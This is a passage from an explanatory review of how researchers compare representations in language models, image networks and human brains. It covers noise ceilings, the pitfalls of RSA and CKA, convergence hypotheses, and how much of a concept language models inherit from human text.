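More recent models give similarity ratings that are closer to people's. Ogg, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *A flexible behavioral method for measuring human and artificial intelligence alignment*, asked models to rate the similarity of every pair among 67 words and compared the ratings with those of eight people. The correlation was 0.776 for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, 0.765 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.456 for the older GPT-3.5. GPT-5-mini's ratings matched people's more closely for pairs from one category, such as a cow and a goat (0.859), than for pairs from different categories, such as a cow and a phone (0.626). The best models tended to rate pairs from different categories near zero, while people still distinguished among them.

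GPT-5-mini's similarity ratings correlated more strongly with a model of how people judge images when it rated words alone (0.749) than when it rated photographs (0.690). Its ratings seem to depend more on text than on images.

### The noise ceiling

A correlation of 0.4 is hard to judge without knowing the noise ceiling, which is the highest score any model could reach with the data at hand. Scans are noisy and people differ, so even a perfect model of what people have in common would not score 1.

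Averaging over people can greatly increase the measured correlation between two geometries. In *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space*, Simkova, Doerig and colleagues (2026) asked 63 people to arrange 100 photographs on a screen so that similar ones lay close together, and to do the same with captions for those photographs. The average photograph and caption arrangements correlated at 0.781. When the researchers compared individuals, the correlation was 0.161. No model could come close to 0.781 when compared with a single person's arrangements, because those data are too variable.

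In RSA, researchers usually estimate a range for the ceiling, as *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* explains. For the lower bound, they correlate each participant's table of distances with the average of the other participants' tables. For the upper bound, they include that participant in the average, which makes the figure too high because the average then contains the participant's own noise. If the bounds were 0.50 and 0.60, a model that scored 0.45 would reach 75 to 90 percent of the ceiling.

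A modest score can look much better when compared with the ceiling, the highest score possible given how inconsistently people choose. In the study by Du and colleagues, 66 dimensions predicted 64 percent of people's odd-one-out choices. Guessing would get 33 percent, and the ceiling was only 67 percent. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports a ceiling of about 68 percent for the same kind of choice, and representations from the language model LLaMA3-70B scored below it.

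A model that reaches the ceiling may still be wrong. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* describes such a model as one that cannot be rejected with the available data, though more data might reveal its shortcomings. Noisy data also lower the ceiling, which makes it easier to reach.

### The standard that another brain meets

The noise ceiling limits the score but does not determine how strict the comparison should be. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2025) proposes setting the strictness by first comparing animals with one another. If researchers cannot pair the neurons of two mice one to one, they should not require such a pairing between a mouse and a network. They also should not allow the network a more flexible mapping than is needed to map one mouse to another.

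The inter-animal transform class is the strictest set of mappings that predicts one animal's neural responses from another's as accurately as possible. Researchers use the same kind of mapping between the model and the animal, in both directions, to test whether the model matches the animal as well as another member of its species would. This is the neural version of the idea that a model need only resemble a person as closely as other people do.

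Thobani and colleagues tested several candidate mappings. A good mapping should predict activity in a brain area of one animal from the same area in another, but not from a different area. They used recordings from six brain areas in 31 mice shown 118 visual stimuli. Matching individual neurons gave the least accurate predictions and distinguished areas less well than linear maps did. The most accurate predictions came from a linear map that also accounted for how a neuron turns its total input into a firing rate. In human fMRI data, where the coarse resolution may hide the effect of this conversion, an ordinary linear map worked best.

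Several image networks scored about the same when the researchers used them to predict human brain activity, but clear differences appeared when the researchers predicted the networks from the brain. The best matches were networks trained to place units with similar responses near each other, as the visual cortex does. The other networks may have contained information that the brain area lacked, which the usual network-to-brain prediction would not reveal.

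The method is still at an early stage. Thobani and colleagues tested only a few kinds of mapping, and recording a small sample of an animal's neurons may distort predictions from brain to model. Their experiments were also about vision, not abstract concepts such as fear or truth.

### What a good score establishes

According to Alex Williams, a high score from an encoding model means that one system contains the information needed to reconstruct the other's responses, whereas a high score from RSA or CKA means that the two systems organize their information similarly.

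Du and colleagues compared the models' dimensions with scans of people looking at photographs, using the dimensions from human choices as the benchmark. By RSA, ChatGPT reached about 60 percent of the benchmark and Gemini about 85 percent. With an encoding model, ChatGPT reached 90 percent and Gemini nearly matched the benchmark. The models and scans were the same, so the difference between the two sets of scores came from the method of comparison.

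A good geometric score is evidence that, under the chosen measure, both systems arrange information about the tested items similarly. For example, it could show that a model and a person both place fear closer to panic than to joy.

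## What a high similarity score does not show

Two systems can get a high similarity score because they arrange the same items in similar ways, even if they have little else in common. Researchers have tested how misleading these scores can be by comparing systems whose similarities and differences they already knew.

### Reorganized networks with the same score

RSA and CKA ignore rotation, so they can give identical results even when the individual units respond to different things. Suppose one unit in a network responds only to a handwritten 3 and another only to an 8. The activations are then (2, 0) for a 3 and (0, 2) for an 8. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives (1.4, 1.4) and (−1.4, 1.4). The first unit now distinguishes the two digits and the second responds equally to both, but the distance between the digits is still 2.8.

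Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, deliberately produced a difference of this kind. They trained small image networks to recognise handwritten digits, using a standard collection of about 60,000 pictures. They trained twenty networks in the ordinary way and another twenty with an extra penalty on the 800 units just before the output. The penalty pushed units that preferred the same digit to respond alike, and units that preferred different digits to respond differently. Units in the ordinary networks responded to several digits to varying degrees, while many in the penalised networks came to specialise in one digit.

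Both groups classified about 98.5 percent of the digits correctly. RSA similarity was 0.958 between ordinary networks and 0.961 between ordinary and specialized ones, while CKA was 0.976 for both comparisons. Another measure treats each unit as a point, positioned by its responses, and compares the shapes of the resulting clouds. On this measure, similarity was 0.958 between ordinary networks but only 0.502 between ordinary and specialized ones.

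The specialized networks also reached their answers differently. Bertram and colleagues estimated how much each unit contributed to each answer by combining its activation with how much a small change in that activation would affect the answer. In the specialized networks, each answer depended on fewer units, and different digits had fewer units in common. Units with similar weights were also more likely to prefer the same digit.

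The evidence that this affected performance is weaker. On heavily blurred pictures, the specialized networks got 28.2 percent right and the ordinary ones 31.8 percent. That difference was statistically significant only when the researchers pooled the heaviest levels of blur.

Recognising digits is an easy task, and Bertram and colleagues leave open whether larger networks would give the same result. Their penalty also changed the units' responses and connections at once, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. RSA and CKA were somewhat sensitive to the change. When the researchers made the penalty five times stronger, RSA fell to 0.897 and CKA to 0.936, though most people would still call these scores high.

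Recordings from animals raise a similar problem. The researchers sampled about 100 of 1,139 neurons from the mouse retina, all from ten tight groups of neurons with similar responses. The RSA score between this sample and the whole population was 0.95. A sample of the same size that covered the full range of responses scored slightly lower, at 0.89. A high score therefore does not show that a sample includes all the kinds of neuron involved in the processing.

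Bertram and colleagues acknowledge that nobody designed these measures to show that two systems share a circuit. Reading a high score as evidence of a shared circuit is a mistake.

Two systems with matching activations may also learn differently. Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Updates*, proved that two tasks can produce identical activations in a network but change its output layer in completely different directions during training. In one test, Sweeney tried to predict which task would best prepare a language model for another. Every task used the same prompts and differed only in which word counted as the right answer. Predictions based on activations were right 20 percent of the time, no better than chance, while a method that also used the model's errors was right 66.7 percent of the time. Similarly, two systems could agree about every zebra so far and still learn different things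 from being told that an okapi is not a zebra.

### The choice of items

Similarity scores also depend on which items researchers compare. To measure this effect, Khaous and Wisniewski chose vowels because they could establish the correct arrangement without consulting any model. The position of a speaker's tongue affects the two lowest resonances of the vocal tract, which software can measure from a recording. Plotting one against the other gives a map of the vowels, with "ee" far from "ah".

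They compared this map with the way 27 systems arrange the same vowels, using recordings in fifteen languages. These are the median RSA scores for five kinds of system:

| System | RSA with the vowel map |
|---|---|
| Trained speech and audio models | 0.90 |
| Standard sound measurements, with no learning | 0.85 |
| Networks that compress audio | 0.84 |
| Untrained networks with random weights | 0.50 |
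| Image network given pictures of the sound | 0.33 |

Untrained networks reached a correlation of 0.50 here, which would look respectable in many studies. Even a network trained only on images scored 0.33. Khaous and Wisniewski therefore use a scale on which an untrained network is at 0 percent and a perfect match is at 100 percent. On that scale, the trained speech models score about 80 percent and the standard sound measurements about 71 percent.

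They then looked at how far one speech model outscored one set of sound measurements. They used English because it had the most vowel categories, 28, which allowed many different selections. With five categories, the speech model's average lead was 0.0545. But when the researchers drew five categories at random, 500 times, the leads from two draws differed by 0.146 on average. So one researcher could report a large lead and another a deficit, using the same recordings and models.

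Adding categories did not change the average lead, but the lead varied much less from draw to draw. Its standard deviation was 0.144 with five categories, 0.047 with twelve and 0.023 with twenty. Odd selections only partly explain the wide spread with five, because the standard deviation was still 0.113 when the researchers kept only sets about as spread out as the vowels of real languages.

Scores also depend on which items researchers include and how they group them. Khaous and Wisniewski merged the 28 English categories into twelve, which raised the scores of the six weakest systems by 0.12 on average and those of the six strongest by only 0.03. The lead of a strong speech model over its untrained counterparts shrank from 0.317 to 0.224. In Polish, the one language where the sound measurements came out ahead, their lead fell from 0.047 to 0.002 when the researchers dropped vowels shorter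 than 100 milliseconds.

Researchers also choose which of a network's layers to report, and they often report the one that scores best. This gives a network with 25 layers 25 chances to do well, while a set of sound measurements has only one. Khaous and Wisniewski estimate that this advantage accounts for 46 percent of speech models' apparent lead. They found the same problem with pictures of simple shapes, where the image network ResNet-50 scored 0.731 at its best layer, ahead of the raw pixels at 0.693. When they used the same relative depth for every network, ResNet-50 scored 0.605, below the pixels.

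Some conclusions still held. The trained speech models outscored the sound measurements on RSA, CKA and a third measure. The ranking of the 27 systems was also similar across different draws of fourteen categories, with a correlation of 0.926, but far less stable across draws of five, at 0.539. Rankings of languages by how well the models captured their vowels were less reliable than rankings of models. When the researchers changed only the distance formula, the old and new language rankings correlated at 0.43.

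These figures come from vowels, and the figures on selecting categories come only from English, so the effects may be larger or smaller elsewhere. But anyone who compares concepts has to make similar choices. A researcher studying emotions must decide whether "dread" and "panic" are separate items, and whether to include words for things other than emotions. Adding words for kitchen utensils would probably raise the score, since almost any system that has learned about words will separate the two groups.

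### Cues that go together

A selection of items is especially misleading when it can't be used to tell apart the cues that two systems use. *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with two systems that receive two measurements of each object. One compares objects by the straight-line distance between their measurements, and the other only by the angle between those measurements as seen from the point (0, 0).

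Suppose birds have the measurements (1, 4), bicycles (4, 1), dogs (1, 1) and airplanes (4, 4). The first system separates things by the distance between their measurements, and the second by the angle. Birds and bicycles are 4.2 apart, and the angle between them is 62 degrees, so both systems separate them. Dogs and airplanes are also 4.2 apart, but the angle between them is zero, so only the first system separates them.

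A researcher who tested only birds and bicycles would find that the two systems have very similar geometries. Testing dogs and airplanes instead would give a low score, though neither system had changed. Dujmović and colleagues call the first result a mimic effect and the score's dependence on the items a modulation effect.

They also found both effects in comparisons involving recordings from human and monkey brains. They argue that misleadingly high scores are likely in practice, because the objects in the usual picture sets fall into categories within broader categories. Animals and vehicles, for instance, differ in shape, texture and typical background. A system that relies on texture could therefore arrange the pictures in much the same way as one that relies on shape.

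This may help explain an inconsistency in research on vision. *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic* points out that image networks get high RSA scores when compared with the visual cortex, but fail to account for the results of most psychological experiments on vision. The philosophical paper *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition* (2024) argues that different similarity measures match different network mechanisms to mechanisms in the brain, and that nothing within the method determines which match is relevant to recognising objects.

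Dujmović and colleagues think that calling similar geometries "similar representations" encourages readers to infer a shared mechanism. A defender of RSA could reply that the phrase is only shorthand, and Dujmović and colleagues accept that many researchers use it this way. But they also object to equating a representation with its geometry, because most psychologists and neuroscientists take a representation to be a relation between a mental state and something in the world. Researchers who suspect that two systems rely on different cues can still use the modulation effect by choosing items that separate those cues, as dogs and airplanes do in this example.

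### Brain scores of language models

The same problem affects comparisons between language models and the brain, most of which use a model's activations to predict brain scans. These predictions can succeed for reasons that have little to do with meaning. The fMRI signal changes slowly, so readings taken a second or two apart tend to be similar whatever the person hears. If researchers scatter the test sentences among the sentences used to fit the predictor, it can partly reproduce neighboring readings. Sentence length can also improve the predictions, since it affects both the model's activations and the listener's brain activity.

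Another concern, noted by Khaous and Wisniewski, is that researchers can predict almost anything from anything if they allow a rich enough set of mappings between two systems. Bertram and colleagues cite experiments by Avitan and Golan, who tested whether this kind of comparison could identify the model that had generated a set of data. The highest-scoring model was often the wrong one.

Some of the studies described earlier can answer part of this criticism. Zada and colleagues tested their predictions on a part of the story they had not used for fitting, so neighboring readings gave little advantage. Their tests across languages helped rule out sound and spelling as explanations, and the object lists that Doerig and colleagues tried helped rule out object names.

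These controls do not exclude every alternative explanation. For example, a long sentence usually stays long in translation, so sentence length could still contribute to a prediction across languages. Researchers can check this by predicting the scans from sentence length and other simple properties, then measuring how much the language model improves the prediction.

### Small correlations that are highly significant

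Researchers often report that a similarity is statistically significant, but a significant correlation can still be small. Significance means that a correlation as large as theirs would be unlikely if the true value were zero.

*A neural network for modeling human concept formation, understanding and communication* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents an image network called CATS Net. For each category, such as apples, it learns a list of twenty numbers, which the researchers call a concept vector. One part of the network uses this vector to control which signals pass through another part, which then classifies a picture as showing an apple or not.

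The researchers compared these vectors with brain scans of 26 people who had named pictures of 95 objects. They used RSA on a region of the visual cortex that responds to objects, and removed whatever the network's input features could explain. The average correlation was 0.04, with a p-value below 0.001.

CATS Net's correlation of 0.04 is about 16 percent of the noise ceiling, the highest possible score, which Guo and colleagues put at 0.25. CATS Net did much better than ResNet-50, a standard image network that scored 0.007, and came fairly close to a model built from people's own similarity judgments, which scored 0.056. All three scores were far below the ceiling.

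Guo and colleagues also compared the controlling part of the network with two sets of brain regions. Its correlation was 0.02 with regions that help people select relevant knowledge, and 0.01 with regions that are active in many kinds of demanding task. The noise ceilings were 0.24 and 0.27, respectively. Guo and colleagues conclude that this part corresponds specifically to the regions for selecting knowledge. The difference between the two correlations is statistically significant but only 0.01.

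Statistical significance also depends on what the test treats as its sample. Guo and colleagues trained thirty copies of the network from different random starting values, averaged each copy's correlation over the 26 people, and tested whether the thirty averages were above zero. The test statistic is the mean divided by its standard error, which shrinks as the number of copies grows. With four times as many copies, the statistic would have roughly doubled, from 9.3 to more than 18, while the correlation stayed at 0.04.

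The small p-value is good evidence that another copy of CATS Net would also correlate with these scans, but it does not show that the result would hold for other people or other objects. A general claim about human brains requires tests that treat both the people and the objects as samples from larger populations. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* describes such tests.

Averaging can make a correlation look larger, as it did when Simkova and colleagues averaged people's arrangements of photographs. The average geometry of the thirty copies of CATS Net correlated at 0.29 with the model based on human similarity judgments, while single copies correlated on average at only between 0.06 and 0.07.

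Guo and colleagues provide stronger evidence by testing whether one network could use another's concept vectors. They trained a teacher network on 100 categories, a student on 99 of them, and a third network to translate the teacher's vectors into the student's. Given the translated vector for the category it had never learned, the student classified pictures as belonging to that category or not with 73 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In another experiment, they trained a network with vectors derived from people's similarity judgments, and it was 70 percent accurate when given the vector for a new category. These experiments show that a network can use vectors from another source to classify pictures from a category it hasn't learned, whereas a correlation can show only that two sets of vectors are arranged similarly.

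### Scores that change when the computation does not

Scores can also be misleadingly low. In the earlier example with a dog, a cat, a car and a truck, making one unit ten times as active lowered both RSA and CKA. If the next layer's weights for that unit were divided by ten, the network's output would stay the same. According to Khaous and Wisniewski, MohammadReza Davari and colleagues showed that it is possible to give CKA arbitrary values without materially changing what a network computes.

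This can happen without any rescaling. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) considers four neurons that together encode a direction. Each responds most strongly to one direction, and its response falls to zero 90 degrees away. Suppose these preferred directions are north, east, south and west. North activates only the first neuron and east only the second, so the two responses have no active neuron in common. The distance between them is 1.4, the same as between the responses to north and south.

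If all four preferences turn by 45 degrees, north activates two neurons equally, and one of them also responds to east. The distance from north to south is still 1.4, but the distance from north to east falls to 1.0. The geometry has changed, but the next layer could recover the direction perfectly from either code. The two codes are equally useful for any task that treats all directions alike, but not for a task in which north has a special meaning.

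Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth found the same effect in networks trained on images. They also showed that a network's geometry can keep drifting during training. Differences in geometry are therefore weak evidence that two systems do different things.

Even when networks learn the same task, the difficulty of what they learn can affect the score. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes small networks that learned to report two properties of their input. RSA was not reliably highest between networks that had learned the same two properties, because some properties were harder to learn than others, which skewed the networks' geometries.

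CKA scores are also biased upward. Bertram and colleagues note that CKA approaches its maximum when a study has few items and many units, as brain studies often do. With thousands of units, even random activations for ten pictures are almost at right angles to one another, so each picture has a large inner product with itself and one close to zero with every other picture. Two systems with random activations would both show this pattern, and CKA would score them as nearly identical. Corrected versions of CKA reduce the problem by leaving out each item's comparison with itself.

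### Controls that make a score informative

Researchers can guard against most of these problems:

- Report the noise ceiling, along with scores for untrained networks and for simple properties such as sentence length.
- List every item and category, and repeat the comparison with other reasonable selections.
- Include items that separate the cues the two systems might be using.
- Compare networks at the same relative depth, or choose the best layer on one set of items and score it on another.
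- When predicting brain activity during a story, test on a whole part that the fitting did not use.
- Test whether the result extends to new people and new items, as well as to new copies of the network.
- Use more than one measure, and correct CKA for bias when there are few items.
- Before claiming a shared mechanism, examine the units and their connections directly.

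## Why separately trained systems come to look alike

Networks that start from different random weights often learn similar features, though nothing in their training compares them. In an early study, *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four copies of an image network on the same photographs, changing only the starting weights. All four reached between 58.6 and 58.9 percent accuracy.

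Li and colleagues matched each unit in one network with the unit in the same layer of another network whose activations correlated with it most closely. In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations near 1, so both networks had learned almost the same feature. The worst had correlations of about 0.3, so some features in one network had no single-unit counterpart in the other. Part of the mismatch may arise because networks can use different numbers of units to cover the same range of inputs. If one network uses six units to cover the range of human faces and another uses five, one of the six has no partner. The researchers concluded that networks tend to share small regions of activation space but not the individual directions within them.

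These four networks had the same design, data and task. Other researchers have since reported similarities between networks that share much less, and they disagree about the cause.

### One model of reality

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that capable networks are all approaching the same statistical model of the world. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are shadows of the same world, and a network that learns from either should model that world more accurately as it improves.

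"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect separately trained systems to develop similar representations. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and networks tend to settle on simple solutions.

They also prove a result for an idealized case. Suppose a network learns to distinguish things that occur together from things paired at random. With enough data, the inner product of its representations of a and b approaches, apart from a constant,

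log [ P(a and b together) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

If dogs appear in 10 percent of scenes, leashes in 5 percent and both in 4 percent, then dogs and leashes appear together 0.04 / 0.005 = 8 times as often as they would by chance. The natural logarithm of 8 is about 2.1. A network trained on photographs of the scenes and one trained on descriptions of them would both arrive at 2.1, and so at the same geometry.

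The proof requires every photograph and description to capture its scene completely, which real ones do not. Huh and colleagues point out that a picture cannot easily convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They therefore suggest that two systems will agree only to the extent that their inputs share information. In support of this, they found that language models matched image networks better when the captions were more detailed.

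The main measure was neighbor overlap. For each item, researchers list the nearest items in each network and calculate what fraction of the two lists is the same. Among 78 image networks, those that performed well on more tasks also resembled one another more. Language models that predicted text better also matched image networks better, but the highest score was only 0.16 out of 1, which means that on average fewer than two of an item's ten nearest neighbors were the same. Two unrelated arrangements of the 1,024 items would score about 0.01, so the agreement is above chance but small.

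One of their examples does concern human concepts. Models that learned which color words occur together in text arranged the colors roughly as people perceive them, and so did a calculation based on which colors occur together in pictures. This is good evidence that people's color geometry can be recovered from more than one source, but weaker evidence about reality in general. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that without a criterion for what determines a representation's content, researchers may mistake a spurious correlation for a shared representation of the world.

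### Overlapping senses, data and goals

Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, explain the same similarities without assuming that systems converge on a common endpoint. An animal's *Umwelt* is the world as that animal perceives it, which depends on its senses and on what matters to it. A bee, for example, sees ultraviolet light but not red. Bosch and colleagues extend the idea to artificial networks, whose Umwelt depends on their design, training data and objective. They expect two systems to agree only as far as these constraints overlap.

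They do not rule out representations that every system shares, such as that of a solid obstacle, which sight, touch, whiskers and echolocation can all reveal. But they would explain such a representation by an overlap between many Umwelts, not by a best way of representing the world.

The two hypotheses differ most in how they interpret differences between systems. Huh and colleagues write that "all strong models are alike, each weak model is weak in its own way". Bosch and colleagues take this to mean that differences are noise, and reply that many differences follow a pattern. For example, most image networks rely on texture where people rely on shape, and networks with different objectives best match different regions of the brain. Among animals, evolutionary distance predicts how similar their patterns of brain connectivity are.

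These patterns are evidence that some differences are not just noise, but they do not refute the Platonic hypothesis. Its proponents already expect systems with different information, or with one narrow purpose, to differ. A better test would use systems that receive the same information but have different goals. If Huh and colleagues are right, these systems should become more alike as they grow more capable and take on more tasks. Bosch and colleagues expect lasting differences and doubt that a bee with more brain capacity and data would come to represent the world as people do.

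Bosch and colleagues also suggest that the networks' agreement with one another and with the human brain might reflect a human Umwelt, the world as humans perceive it. Most of the networks in these studies learned from photographs that people took, often of categories that people named, and their designs borrow from human vision. To test this idea, the researchers propose training networks on very different data, including neglected senses such as smell and echolocation, and checking which animals the networks come to resemble.

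### Few solutions to a hard task

A third explanation is the difficulty of the task. The philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Dan Yamins argued in 2024 that the harder a task is, the fewer solutions it has, so any two systems that solve it will probably be similar. They called this the contravariance principle. Yamins and Nayebi (2026) turned it into a set of theorems in *Contravariance Theory*.

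Two layers are weakly aligned if a linear map converts the activations of one into those of the other, and strongly aligned if their individual units match one to one, apart from rescaling. The units of weakly aligned layers can usually differ, but Yamins and Nayebi prove that a hard task can force them to match.

Suppose one network has two units that receive the signals x and y, and another has two that receive x + y and x − y. A reversible linear map converts either pair into the other, so the networks are weakly aligned at this point. Each unit then replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The first network's outputs bend where x = 0 and where y = 0, while the second's bend where x + y = 0 and where x − y = 0. A reversible linear map cannot move or remove a bend, so the next layers cannot be weakly aligned if they use these outputs. Therefore, if two networks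 are weakly aligned both before and after this step, their bends must coincide, and so must their units.

This holds only for units that the task uses, meaning that the inputs push the unit across its bend and the next layer uses its output. Yamins and Nayebi measure a task's difficulty by how many such units a layer needs. If a task needs at least 60 such units in a layer of 100, at least 60 percent of that layer's units must match.

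Yamins and Nayebi's main theorem extends the result to earlier layers. If two networks of the same depth are weakly aligned at the final layer, and no earlier layer contains redundant units, then their units match one to one at every earlier layer. The exceptions occupy a vanishingly small part of the space of possible weights. Yamins and Nayebi call this "zippering" and also prove a version for networks whose final layers match only approximately.

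They conclude that, if these conditions hold, convergence between artificial networks and brains is probably inevitable. But nobody has established that trained networks or brains lack redundant units, or that training avoids the exceptional cases. On an easy task, equally accurate networks can have quite different units, as Bertram and colleagues' handwritten-digit networks did. By contrast, Yamins and Nayebi cite a study that found harder tasks made the activity of separately trained networks more similar, even as their weights became more different.

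For transformers, the theory predicts that units will match inside the perceptron and attention steps. It predicts only weak alignment in the running list of activations to which those steps add their results, so it gives no reason to expect individual numbers in that list to correspond.

The theorems also cover two solutions to the same task. Predicting text is not the task that shaped human brains. Yamins and Nayebi expect much less agreement between systems that learned different tasks about the same world.

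### What remains after correcting for size

Similarity scores tend to rise with the size of the networks, even when the networks have nothing in common. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two causes. Wider networks produce more activations per item, which adds to the upward bias of measures such as CKA. Deeper networks also give researchers more layers to search for the best match. Larger models are usually more capable, so these effects could make capable models look alike even if their representations have not converged.

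To correct for this, they shuffled the items in one network, so that a photograph of a dog might be paired with a caption about a bridge, and searched all the layers again for the best score. Many shuffles show how high the score can go by chance. They set a threshold that chance exceeds no more than 5 percent of the time, and rescaled the scores above it:

calibrated score = (observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

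An observed score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25 becomes 0.20, and anything below the threshold becomes zero.

They applied this correction to 204 pairs of language and image models, following the procedure of Huh and colleagues. CKA scores correlated with the language models' ability at 0.86 before the correction and 0.45 after it, which means that much of the apparent trend had come from size. For neighbor overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85. More capable language models shared more neighbors with the image models, but the distances between those neighbors did not become more similar.

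Gröger and colleagues therefore propose the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighborhoods. They regard it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, since two systems with the same overall geometry must also have the same neighborhoods, though the reverse is not true. If it holds for emotions, capable systems should place fear next to panic, but they may disagree on how far fear is from pride.

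*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the important contrast is between links and distances, not between local and global. The researchers connected all the items in each model with the shortest possible network of links, then counted how many links two models shared. After the same correction, this overlap also rose with model size. They then gave less weight to shared links whose lengths differed between the models. When a difference of about 10 percent cut a link's weight to roughly a third, only 35 percent of the overlap remained. The trend with model size weakened as they made the penalty stricter.

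The result supports the view that distances do not converge, but it is weaker evidence of global agreement. The shortest network always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbor, so the measure is partly local. Its scores correlated at 0.968 with neighbor overlap across the 204 pairs.

On either account, the evidence supports a weaker claim than the original hypothesis. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) ranks the possible kinds of agreement by strictness, with the Platonic claim as the strictest and neighbor overlap among the least strict.

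### Language models before training

All three explanations assume that similarity comes from learning. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, tested this by comparing trained language models to versions with random weights. They used 14 models from eight families and 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness, and took the activations at the last token of each problem. The average CKA score was 0.612 between two trained models and 0.864 between two untrained ones.

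They conclude that the transformer design makes models similar from the start and that training drives them apart. Untrained transformers do have some structure. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) describes how the last-token activations for different inputs move closer together as they pass through random layers. Untrained models probably also give similar activations to problems that share many words, since attention mixes information from different positions even before training.

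The study leaves room for doubt, however, because Usama and Chang used CKA without correcting its upward bias. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) obtained a score of 0.976 from two sets of random numbers, with 200 items and 8,192 dimensions, while the corrected version of CKA gave 0.001. This bias cannot fully explain the result, because neighbor overlap was also higher in the untrained models (0.592, against 0.435), and chance would give only around 0.01.

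The trained score also varies with the layer. Usama and Chang report 0.944 at middle layers and 0.917 at deep ones, both higher than the untrained average. Their four types of problem may also affect the scores. Mathematics problems look different from questions about common misconceptions, so even an untrained model might separate them by their wording.

Other comparisons gave different results. Tang and colleagues compared seven unrelated language models on 200 questions from a single collection, using CKA corrected for bias, and found that trained models were more alike than untrained ones. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) compared one pair of models and found that CKA fell sharply with training while neighbor overlap rose. He suggests that a few very large activations in the trained models distorted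 CKA.

| Comparison | Measure | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usama and Chang, 14 models | CKA | 0.864 | 0.612 |
| | Neighbor overlap | 0.592 | 0.435 |
| Cárdenas Piepereit, 2 models | CKA | 0.81–0.82 | 0.013–0.015 |
| | Neighbor overlap | 0.05–0.06 | 0.18–0.30 |
| Tang and colleagues, 7 models | Corrected CKA | 0.46 | 0.69 |

*The Platonic Defense* (2026) reports that, outside language, self-supervised encoders, which learn without labels, were 30 to 100 times more aligned after training than before. The three copies of BERT that Zada and colleagues trained on different languages were also more alike than untrained ones. Training probably makes models more similar in some respects, but the result depends on the measure and the items used.

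Even so, the common argument that two trained models learned the same thing because they score 0.6 or 0.7 does not hold if untrained models can score as high. Researchers also cannot simply subtract the untrained score from the trained one, because training may replace an arrangement based on shared words with one based on meaning, and the two arrangements could produce equal scores for different reasons.

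A more informative test separates wording from meaning. Cárdenas Piepereit checked whether models placed related concepts closer together than random pairs when their names looked nothing alike. He also tested untrained versions of two of the models, and none of the 20 tests on them found this pattern. After training, one of the two showed it at all five layers tested and the other only at its first and last. Near-synonyms were harder, and only one of four trained models grouped them reliably at every layer. Architecture alone did not produce these relations, and some trained models learned them better than others.

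Usama and Chang also found that models were more alike on problems that most of them failed (0.897) than on problems that most of them solved (0.830). This fits poorly with the idea that models converge as they come to represent the world more accurately. Mathematics was the exception, with 0.76 for hard problems and 0.89 for easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work in similar ways. This explanation would fit the contravariance principle, but they proposed it only after seeing the results.

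### Convergence as evidence of a shared problem

When biologists find the same solution in separate lineages, they infer that the lineages faced a similar problem. Photoreceptors, for instance, evolved several times in animals that could benefit from detecting light. Similarly, when separately trained networks develop the same feature, this suggests that something in the task, the data or the design favors it, which is evidence for analogy rather than homology. With language models, the data are an especially likely cause, because the models learn from much the same human writing and so are not fully independent.

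If we know what problem a system is trained to solve, we can sometimes predict which concepts it will represent. People who are afraid run away, call for help and make poor decisions, so a system that has to predict what people write will do better if it keeps track of who is afraid. We could therefore expect a capable language model to have a feature for fear, even before anyone looked for one. Finding that feature in ten models instead of one would strengthen the case that the task favors it.

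This does not tell us how the feature works. Bats and dolphins both locate prey by echo, but most bats make their calls in the larynx and dolphins make theirs in the nasal passages. Of the explanations here, only contravariance theory could support a claim about mechanism, because it can require individual units to match. But it does so only for networks that solve the same task, layer by layer, without redundant units, and nobody has shown that a person and a language model come close to meeting those conditions.

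Agreement among models does not guarantee a human concept, either, because two models could converge on a distinction for which people have no adequate concept, as Pierucci and colleagues point out. Researchers still have to compare the feature with people directly, and they can use the Umwelt hypothesis to decide where to look for differences. A model and a person both have to predict what frightened people say and do, so their concepts of fear should agree in that respect. Only the person has to notice a racing heart or decide whether to run, so a model's feature is less likely to match the parts of the concept that serve those purposes.

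## Where the feature came from: what a model inherits from human text

A language model may have a feature for fear because tracking fear helps it predict text, or because the people who wrote that text already had the concept. The second explanation resembles inheritance, although nothing biological passes from writer to model. Whether it counts as inheritance depends on how much of a concept can pass through text.

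### The case for descent

In *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025) describe a vocabulary as a store of abstractions that earlier generations worked out. Very few people could invent number words, but children readily learn them with the rest of their language. People who have no number words struggle to represent exact quantities, even if they live among people who count. Deaf children who grow up without a conventional sign language also have difficulty with spatial reasoning and with working out what other people think. Words therefore seem to help people form some concepts, as well as label concepts they already have.

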